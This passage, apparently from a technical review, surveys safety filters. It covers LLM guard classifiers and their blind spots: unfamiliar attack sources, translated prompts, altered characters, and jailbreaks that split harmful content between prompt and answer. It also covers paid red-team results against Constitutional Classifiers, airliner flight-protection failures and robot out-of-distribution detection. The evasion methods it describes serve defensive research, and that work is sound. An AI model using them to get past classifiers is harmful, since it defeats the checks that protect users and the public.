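A classifier can also be confident about prompts unlike any it has seen. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested five classifiers based on word and character frequencies. On familiar sources, the best nearly matched a language model trained for the same task. On attacks from five new sources, all five had an F1 score below 43 out of 100. Since 97% of the prompts in that test were attacks, each classifier caught roughly a quarter of them at most.

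The failure is hard to notice because a word that never occurred in training has almost no weight, so the classifiers rate an attack in unfamiliar words as harmless rather than uncertain. They confidently passed 72% of the new attacks. This undermines a common way of saving money, in which a cheap classifier handles the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a better classifier. In Majhi and colleagues' version, the better classifier received only 20% of the prompts from the new sources, and the whole system's F1 score rose to just 57.

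### The same request in another language

Translating a prompt changes almost every token but not the request. In early tests described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open classifier for prompts, a classifier trained only on English missed translated harmful prompts far more often than English ones. The developers then added translations of the harmful training examples but not of the harmless ones. The resulting classifier treated any non-Latin script as a sign of danger and scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

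To fix this, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart for each type of harmful prompt, with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary, then translated both into 46 languages. They also had to limit the share of harmless translations, because too many made the classifier miss more harmful prompts in English. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller version of HaloGuard misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger version misses 7.7%, and the report gives its false-positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. These averages don't show whether the gap has closed in any particular language.

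Checking the translations was hardest in the languages with the least training text. The developers used a language model to reject translations that had lost the harmful intent of the original. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found to be accurate. The developers then switched this check off for Amharic and similar cases, so the training data for these languages has fewer safeguards against mistakes.

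A less demanding approach is to train on a few languages and rely on their similarity to others. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) grouped 100 languages by how a multilingual model represents them and trained a classifier on 13, with at least one from each group. They tested it on English and on 11 languages that were not in its training set and have little text available for training.

| Version of CREST | F1 in English | F1 in the 11 untrained languages | Lowest score |
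|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 83.7 | 77.7 to 85.7 | Thai |
| Larger | 86.3 | 82.6 to 86.3 | Icelandic |

The larger version lost less than four points even in its weakest language. Icelandic was difficult even though it uses the familiar Latin alphabet. Bansal and Mishra suggest that its complicated word forms break into many small tokens, which makes sentences harder to represent.

However, both the training examples and these test prompts were machine translations. Prompts translated from English rarely contain local slang, and they describe the harms that English speakers thought of. On an untranslated dataset about cultural norms, the larger version scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. That dataset differs in subject as well as form, so the low scores cannot be attributed to language alone.

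These studies test classifiers, but a chatbot can also be trained to decline requests without a separate filter, and such refusals follow a different pattern. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of models from five companies, ten times each. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were most vulnerable in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The researchers had expected models to be least safe in less-resourced languages, as GPT models often were in Swahili or Javanese.

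The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the question, so Zhang and colleagues checked for incomprehension. They found it in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again most vulnerable in English.

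Many of the 22 configurations are the same model with different randomness settings, so they are not independent cases. Several of the models are also small or have newer successors. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that a model which refuses well in English must be weakest in other languages. It also means that a developer has to test the classifier and the model together in each language, because a classifier that is weak in Swahili matters less if the model behind it refuses reliably in Swahili.

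### Altered characters, long texts and other media

Unusual spelling and encoding also change the tokens. Majhi and colleagues altered the characters in their test prompts and found that the ranking of classifiers reversed. On ordinary text from familiar sources, the best frequency-based classifier and a fine-tuned Gemma model had F1 scores within one point of each other. On altered text, the frequency-based classifier scored more than 26 points higher, although it had done badly on new sources of attacks. A small language model with a different architecture, Mamba, was more consistent, with an F1 of 96.0 on ordinary text and 92.7 on altered text. Each change of form has its own error rate, so a single robustness figure would not describe these classifiers.

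HaloGuard's developers handled altered text much as they handled translation, applying the same alterations to harmful and harmless training examples so that an odd format would not count as evidence of harm.

Length can cause errors even if every word is ordinary. HaloGuard was trained on texts of up to 1,200 tokens, and a classifier that reads only the start or end of a longer document misses the rest. HaloGuard therefore also has a version that reads overlapping sections of a long text and flags the whole text if any section is flagged. This version covers the whole text but has more chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. If it wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless sections and its errors are independent, it will flag 16% of harmless texts that have four sections.

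Some classifiers can't take certain kinds of input. A text classifier can't process an image or a sound recording, so the system needs either a second classifier for that medium or software that converts the input to text. The conversion adds its own errors. If the software recovers the words from 90% of harmful recordings and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%. Structured descriptions of the software tools that agents use can also be a problem. Fomin could not test two common guard models, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard, on attacks against agents because neither accepts these descriptions.

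### Reading the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system Anthropic developed to guard its Claude models. Its developers write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is allowed, and a language model generates training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a weakness in this division of labour. Attackers could get an answer that looked harmless to a reader who hadn't seen the prompt. The same answer can be harmless after one prompt and dangerous after another, and a classifier that reads only the answer treats the two situations as the same, as some of the robots' encoders did.

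Their solution is an exchange classifier, which rereads the prompt and answer together as the answer grows. This can introduce a new error if the classifier judges the prompt instead of the answer. Lek and colleagues found that the prompt changed the verdict on an answer in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guard models, compared with 6% for LLaDA-Guard. An exchange classifier should use the prompt to interpret the answer but should not flag a polite refusal because the request was harmful.

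The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, a probe on Claude's own activations does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For that traffic, the final decision uses a weighted average of the probe's score and a separate classifier's score.

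Probes may help because a model has to work out what a disguised request means in order to answer it well, so its activations may reveal the meaning even if the words do not. A probe and a separate classifier also made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, which is why combining them helped. But Fomin's results show that probes can learn the form of their training data too. His probes were simpler and ran on smaller models, so the gap may be a different size for Claude. The screening stage also has the weakness that Majhi and colleagues identified, since the second stage never checks an attack that the probe confidently passes.

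Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each version by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
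|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the rate for harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but according to the paper it is the share of all queries refused, harmful or not. The table also shows a smaller drop, of about a third, from the previous generation's 0.073%.

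Either way, the system wrongly refuses at most one query in 2,000, far below the 10% false-positive rate of the misuse monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may be wrongly refused more often than other users.

### 1,700 hours of attacks

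The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Their work is better evidence about changes of form than a fixed set of prompts, because a tester who is refused can try another wording, format or disguise. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight questions. The system therefore makes a successful attack time-consuming for people with the skills and tools of these testers.

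Some disguises also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a test of advanced science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive a poor answer, but the difference between the two results suggests that other disguises could reduce accuracy less.

The counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the exchange classifier were no more robust than the old pair, a result at least as favourable as 2 attacks against 13 would occur about a quarter of the time. For the final system, one success in 198,000 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.024 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the old pair. Both calculations assume independent attempts, but a tester makes thousands of attempts while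 refining one idea, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent attempts would provide.

The paid testers also found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the third system in the table, but experts from outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find such an attack therefore does not show that none exists, and someone could still find one that works against the final system. The testing also provides no evidence about other kinds of harm, such as fraud, because the eight questions and the rules behind the training data covered only weapons.

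## What happens when flight protection trusts a faulty sensor?

Ice, water and electronic faults can feed an airliner's flight envelope protection false data about how the aircraft is flying. Unlike the disguised requests that a content classifier has to handle, these errors are not deliberate. Flight recorders preserve the sensor readings and the computers' commands, so investigators can trace the failures step by step.

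### Stalls and how protection prevents them

A wing produces more lift as its angle of attack increases, up to a critical angle that is often around 15° at low speed. Beyond that angle, the air separates from the top of the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. The critical angle is smaller near the speed of sound, so stall protection also needs the Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound).

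AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* (2015), which retells a German investigation, explains how stall protection works on a modern Airbus in manual flight. When the measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold called Alpha Prot, the pilot's sidestick directly selects the angle of attack. Pulling it all the way back gives Alpha Max, the highest angle the flight control computers allow. A pilot who does this therefore gets close to the maximum lift instead of stalling.

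Unlike most robots, an airliner cannot stop to stay safe, so its stall protection lowers the nose instead. If a faulty sensor falsely indicates a stall, this can put an aircraft that is flying normally into a dive.

### What a comparison of three sensors assumes

The Airbus A320 and A330 families measure angle of attack with three small vanes that turn with the airflow. A separate unit processes each vane's signal. The flight control computers compare the three values and reject one that differs too much from the other two.

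If each vane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking on any flight, and the vanes stick independently, two of them stick on about 3 flights in 100 million. If 1% of each vane's failures instead have a cause, such as trapped water, that also makes a second vane stick, two vanes stick on about 1.5 flights in a million, 50 times as often. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures.

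A common cause also tends to make the wrong readings agree. Vanes that break in unrelated ways usually show different angles, but two that freeze within a minute of each other in a steady climb will show nearly the same angle and outvote the working one. The computers would receive the same three numbers if only the third vane were faulty, so no voting rule can distinguish the two situations.

Even when only one source is wrong, the comparison depends on assumptions about how its errors behave over time.

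### Qantas 72: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of the three units that supply air and motion data began to send brief false values, or spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. It sent the false angles of attack as valid data, without a fault message. The other two units worked normally throughout.

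The computers averaged two of the three angles, one from each side of the fuselage (units 1 and 2), instead of taking the middle value. They did this because vanes on opposite sides can give different readings when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. If either angle differed too much from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live data.

This method coped with a single spike, but another spike arriving just as the 1.2 seconds ended could enter the average. If the true angle were 2° and the spike 50°, for example, the average would be 26°, far beyond a normal stall angle, while the middle value would still be 2°.

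Two minutes after the first false data, the computers pitched the nose down to 8.4° below the horizon. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The aircraft lost 650 feet, then another 400 in a second pitch-down less than three minutes later. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries. At least 60 passengers had been seated without their seat belts fastened.

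The ATSB knew of two other flights with the same kind of data fault, but neither led to a dive. This was the only known case of the algorithm's weakness causing a pitch-down command in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The investigators classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and certification rules generally allow about one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours. One event in 28 million hours is within that limit, but the 95% confidence upper bound on the true rate is 1.7 in ten million, which is above it.

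When Airbus developed the system in the early 1990s, it carried out peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations. None revealed the problem, because the engineers had not fully considered what frequent spikes would do. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that, according to the ATSB, wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen vanes outvote the third

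The redesign deals with one faulty source, but a Lufthansa A321 had two on 5 November 2014. It took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain, and the first vane froze at a reading of 4.2° during the climb. A minute later, the second froze at 4.6°. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the computers discarded the third vane's correct reading because the other two were similar.

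The frozen readings were harmless at first, but Alpha Prot falls as the Mach number rises, and the aircraft was getting faster. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the co-pilot noticed shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet that the band marking the protected speeds on the airspeed scale had grown abnormally. He reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft speed up, then switched off the autopilot.

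Both actions would have made sense if the aircraft had really been too slow. However, a higher speed lowers Alpha Prot further, and switching off the autopilot removed a margin of one degree. With the autopilot on, the system intervenes only when the measured angle is one degree above Alpha Prot. In manual flight, it intervenes at Alpha Prot itself, which was now 4.2°. The computers were using a reading of about 4.5°.

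Normally, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack, so the protection eases off. The frozen vanes showed the same angle however far the nose dropped, so the computers kept pushing the nose down. Within 15 seconds, the co-pilot was pulling the sidestick three quarters of the way back, yet the nose went from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below. The aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute when the captain took over. He pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent after the aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet.

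The captain then had to hold the stick about halfway back to stay level. A technician on the ground first suggested switching off the third air data unit, the one with the working vane, and nothing changed. Between 40 and 50 minutes after the dive (accounts differ), the crew switched off the second unit instead. The computers had already rejected the third, so only one remained, and the system reverted to a simpler mode without Alpha Protection. The crew no longer had to pull on the stick, and they landed safely in Munich.

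Frozen vanes can also cause a false negative. A vane that freezes at a small angle keeps showing that angle as the aircraft approaches a stall, so the protection does not start. Flight Safety Foundation describes an A320 that stalled and crashed near Perpignan in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. Ice had blocked its vanes while the crew was checking how it behaved at low speed. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the vanes, and water entered two of them and later froze. French investigators mainly blamed the crew's improvised procedures, but the crew also did not know that the vanes had jammed.

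After the Lufthansa incident, a US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace certain vanes, and to inspect others and test their heating. These measures make a common-cause failure less likely, but two matching errors can still outvote a correct reading.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

A wrong reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor started the chain of events in each of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

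The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack was high in manual flight with the flaps up. The MAX's larger engines sit farther forward than those of earlier 737s, which makes the nose rise more readily at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to meet the certification rules on how the controls must feel in that condition. MCAS did not compare the pilot's commands with a limit, and a pilot could still stall the aircraft, so it was not envelope protection in the strict sense. Like Alpha Protection, however, it could push the nose down against the pilot's wishes because of a false reading.

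The 737 has two angle-of-attack vanes, but the original MCAS used only one on each flight. Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5°. A pilot could stop the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them if the reading was still high. Because the limit applied to each activation separately, repeated activations could move the tail by more than 2.5°, just as a shelf can be overloaded even if no single item exceeds a 5 kg limit.

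On the Lion Air flight, a badly calibrated vane read about 21° too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the co-pilot, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the sea. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely.

The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian and American investigators disagree about why the vane failed.

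In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted activation by recognizing the tail's movement within seconds and carrying out a standard procedure. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement without the other alarms that a faulty vane sets off, such as a stall warning and an alert that the airspeed readings disagree.

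A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The environment model included the pilots' reaction time, and Boeing's estimate was too optimistic, like the braking filter's value for tyre grip.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both vanes and stay off if they disagree by more than 5.5°. Comparing two vanes cannot reveal which one is wrong, but MCAS can safely stop working because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The new version acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

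### JetBlue 1230: corrupted data inside a computer

Better sensors may not help if the fault is in the computer that uses their readings. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), records an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries.

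BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds. It probably happened while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the flight path. JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the faulty computer and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026).

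In a statement on 28 November, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In its alert to airlines, the company traced the vulnerability to one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that the fix might affect about 6,000 jets. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight.

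The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American version of the order, estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft it covers might need the work. In the worst case, a faulty ELAC could move the elevator sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The remedy was to return to the previous software version.

A high-energy particle can corrupt data by flipping a single bit in a chip. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that avionics engineers usually guard against this with several computing channels that check one another. For the A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues also added protection in software. They stored three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others. He suspects that L104 added a function that lacked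 such protection, but says he can only guess.

Investigators have not confirmed that radiation caused the JetBlue incident. The NTSB's preliminary report mentions a concern about the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, and Daniels wrote in May 2026 that the inquiry was still open. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator EASA issued in July, calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

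Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and the ELAC's manufacturer, Thales. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers contrast the radiation explanation with the French notice, which points to the switch between computers. Both explanations could be right, because data corrupted by radiation might have caused the fault that led to the switch.

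### How many accidents does protection prevent?

A false intervention that injures passengers leads to an investigation, but when protection prevents a stall, the flight usually continues, and there may be no public record of what would have happened without it.

US Airways flight 1549 is a well-documented success for flight protection. The A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds in January 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived. The NTSB found that envelope protection let the captain pull the sidestick fully back just before impact without risking a stall. But it also found that the same software weakened some of his nose-up commands.

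In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic. The measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the system switched to a mode without stall protection, as designed. One pilot repeatedly pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. With working protection and correct sensor data, the same commands should not have caused a stall.

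Airbus's published accident statistics show that airliners with envelope protection lose control in flight much less often than the generation before them. Airbus has an interest in that conclusion, and the newer aircraft differ in other ways, such as better displays and warning systems, so the statistics cannot show how much of the improvement comes from protection.

The false interventions on Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829 killed nobody, and the one on Qantas 72 was extremely rare. Protection probably prevents more harm than it causes, although nobody has a reliable figure for the difference. The 346 deaths on the two 737 MAX flights are strong evidence against giving one unchecked sensor so much power, but weaker evidence against envelope protection that uses several sensors.

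### Designing for a wrong reading

A barrier filter can allow for measurement error of a known size, but a frozen vane's error grows as the aircraft's real angle moves away from the angle at which the vane froze. Heating and inspecting the vanes makes freezing less likely. To detect a vane that freezes anyway, a computer needs a source of data that works differently and so is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

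Angle of attack can also be estimated from the difference between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going. The Lufthansa jet was pointing 3.5° below the horizon and descending at 4,000 feet per minute. At Mach 0.675, its path sloped down by nearly 6°, so in still air its angle of attack was only about 2°. This estimate would have supported the third vane against the two that showed about 4.5°. But an upward gust of 10 metres per second would change the real angle by nearly 3° without immediately changing the estimate. The method is therefore better at settling a lasting disagreement between vanes than at replacing them. European regulators pressed Boeing to develop a calculated third value for the 737 MAX.

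A designer can also limit the filter's authority, meaning how far it can move the controls. This reduces the harm a mistaken filter can do, but may leave it too weak to prevent a real danger. Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6° of tail movement, then raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that it needed more at low speed. On the 777, Boeing chose soft limits, which make the controls heavier near a stall but let the pilot override them by pulling harder. The pilot can therefore overcome a false reading, but can also stall the aircraft by mistake.

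A further option is to revert to simpler control laws, the rules that turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus uses three main levels:

| Control law | What the sidestick does | Stall protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a change in the flight path | The computers keep the angle of attack below a limit |
| Alternate | Much the same as in normal law | Warnings, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
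| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | Warnings only |

Simpler laws need fewer reliable inputs, but the system has to detect when to switch to them. On Lufthansa 1829, two readings agreed, so the computers stayed in normal law until the crew switched off a second air data unit. Switching also leaves more to the pilots, often while they are dealing with confusing alarms. On Air France 447, the computers detected that the airspeed readings were unreliable, but the crew did not control the aircraft safely without protection.

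Finally, pilots need a switch that disconnects a faulty filter, and they have to be able to find it easily and know when to use it. The Lufthansa crew found no checklist for their problem, so EASA later ordered airlines to introduce one. A simple switch also lets pilots turn off protection that is working correctly, and they may be tempted to if it often intervenes without good reason, a familiar concern with fighter aircraft. Some failures happen too quickly for any switch to help, such as the first pitch-down command on Qantas 72, which ended in less than two seconds, before the crew could have diagnosed it.

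## Can a filter tell that its model no longer applies?

The crew of Lufthansa 1829 needed at least 40 minutes to disconnect the faulty data from the flight computers. A filter that detected such a problem could become more cautious, or switch to a simpler mode, long before a person worked out what was wrong. To detect the problem, it needs some measurable sign that its environment model no longer fits the world.

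### Three signs of trouble

When a self-driving car leaves a dry road for a snowy one, its filter could pick up the change in several ways:

- **Unfamiliar input.** The camera image is unlike those in the training data, and a detector scores how unusual it is.
- **Disagreement.** Engineers train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models usually agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce, so widely differing predictions suggest unknown territory.
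- **Prediction error.** The filter compares the car's position with the one its model predicted a moment earlier.

The filter can score the image and the disagreement before the car acts. It can't compute prediction error until the car has moved, but prediction error is the only one of the three that depends on how the world responded.

### Treating the unknown as an obstacle

A learned world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in conditions it has never seen. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained such a model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two areas. In the training data, the car never entered one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car enter the area.

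A detector that looks only at the predicted latent may miss the problem, because the latent after the jump looks normal. The researchers' filter, UNISafe, therefore checks the step that led there. An ensemble (a group of separately trained models) predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action, and the filter calculates

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

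where H measures how spread out a prediction is. For a simple choice between outcomes, H is −ln of the sum of the squared probabilities. If two models each give a block a 50% chance of falling left and a 50% chance of falling right, the disagreement is zero, because they agree that the outcome is random. If one model gives "left" 90% and the other gives "right" 90%, it is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. The score thus separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary chance.

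UNISafe counts every step whose unfamiliarity score exceeds a threshold as a failure, just as it counts a collision. It then computes the safe set and fallback policy as usual, so the robot keeps away from states that would force it into unfamiliar ones. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration on familiar data. This limits how often the filter flags familiar steps, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, of which they had no examples.

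In one test, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The table shows how well filters based on different scores classified the car's states.

| Score | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the latent | 99% | 56% |
| Rarity of the latent and action together | 98% | 87% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 93% | 95% |
| Ensemble disagreement, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

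Disagreement gave the best balance, but only with a well-chosen threshold.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. It failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30% with a filter that covered only the recorded kinds of failure, and 20% with UNISafe. A filter using a cruder uncertainty score, which did not separate randomness from the model's lack of knowledge, reduced failures to 18%, but the arm ran out of time in 28% of trials, compared with 8% for UNISafe. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled a real Jenga tower, and fewer toppled it with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty.

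### When every model makes the same mistake

Models trained on the same data can share an error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal show this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast inside a slippery zone. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives without the zone. The ensemble's members made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement score stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across the whole map, the score was about the same inside the zone as outside it.

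Huriot and colleagues' adaptive filter also let the car collide. It compares two safety assessments, but both came from training in the same incorrect model, so they could agree and still be wrong about the car.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the model's error as the distance between the latent it predicted and the latent the encoder computes from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius. The filter searches all latents within that radius of its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. For example, suppose the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.4 and the fallback takes over at 0.15. If recent errors were small, the lowest value within the radius might be 0.35, so the planner continues. Larger errors widen the search, which might then find a value of 0.1, so the fallback takes over.

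A cap on the radius keeps the search close to latents that the model can represent sensibly. The filter starts at the cap because it has no record of errors yet, and relaxes if the predictions prove accurate. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car around the obstacle.

### A vase and a tomato

The researchers next simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, their error-driven filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the alternatives. They then made the model less accurate by changing the time step it assumed or giving it old images. Their filter now had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, so the arm often stalled. Their filter also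 left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the planner's training hadn't covered resuming after an intervention. Someone who cares much more about avoiding damage than about finishing the task might prefer UNISafe.

A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded movements through four filters, for 480 runs in all. In familiar conditions, every filter rescued many of the movements that would have missed the bin. When the arm suddenly jerked the pan, the error-driven filter and UNISafe still rescued many, while the other two largely failed. When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the best older filter rescued half as many as the new error-driven filter. Cao and Bansal suggest that UNISafe reacted too weakly because old images still produced familiar-looking latents.

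Each condition included only 20 movements that would have failed. The commands were also recorded in advance, so they could not change after an intervention, whereas a real planner might keep sending commands that the filter vetoes or fail to recover. Searching for low safety values increased the filter's computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, still within the 67 milliseconds available.

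Cao and Bansal prove a guarantee about prediction errors, not accidents. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 45% + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For a run of 170 steps, or about 11 seconds, that limit is 55%. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false if the calibration runs contain no recovery movements.

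### What no detector of unfamiliar inputs can do

A detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs will also flag 5% of new ones if the new conditions produce inputs with the same distribution as before. No algorithm can avoid this, because the old and new inputs are statistically identical. When the distributions differ, the total-variation distance between them limits how much the detector's alarm rate can rise, just as it limits a calibrated filter's misses. If the distance is 0.1, the detector flags at most 15% of the new inputs.

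Watching for longer can help, because a hundred images together may reveal a change that is barely visible in any single one. But if a wet road looks exactly like a dry one to the camera, more images will not help.

A detector can also flag too much, because almost every image is new in some respect. To be useful, it has to ignore harmless differences, such as a parked car of an unusual colour, and respond to dangerous ones, such as a slight shine on the tarmac. Familiar data alone do not show which differences affect safety, so somebody has to supply that knowledge through labels or the choice of what to measure.

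Rarity scores can also mislead when an input consists of many numbers. If a latent contains 1,000 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the probability density is highest where every number is zero, yet nearly all real latents lie about √1000 ≈ 32 units from that point. A detector that flags only low density would therefore rate a latent of all zeros as the most familiar input possible, even though such a latent would be extremely unusual.

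An ensemble is not guaranteed to detect new conditions either. Seo and colleagues point out that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar conditions. Their ensemble is also separate from the world model that the filter uses, so disagreement among its members may not reflect that model's uncertainty.

### Errors that arrive too late

The slippery zone was a favourable case for a filter driven by prediction error, because the extra speed affected every movement. The wet road from the first section is harder to detect. At a steady 20 m/s, the car behaves the same on wet tarmac as on dry, so the model predicts its position correctly. The wrong value for tyre grip causes a prediction error only when the filter brakes, and by then the car is too close to the obstacle to stop.

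A machine can sometimes test its model in advance. Gao and colleagues note that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force. But a car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², slows equally well on either surface. To discover that the tyres allow only 5 m/s², it would have to try to brake harder than that, which is uncomfortable for passengers and risky if another car is close behind.

A good recent record therefore supports a model only for the actions and conditions it covers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without the test driver intervening. The paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions, but adds that people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Even without such a change, a million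 miles without an intervention rules out only failure rates above about three per million miles, at 95% confidence.

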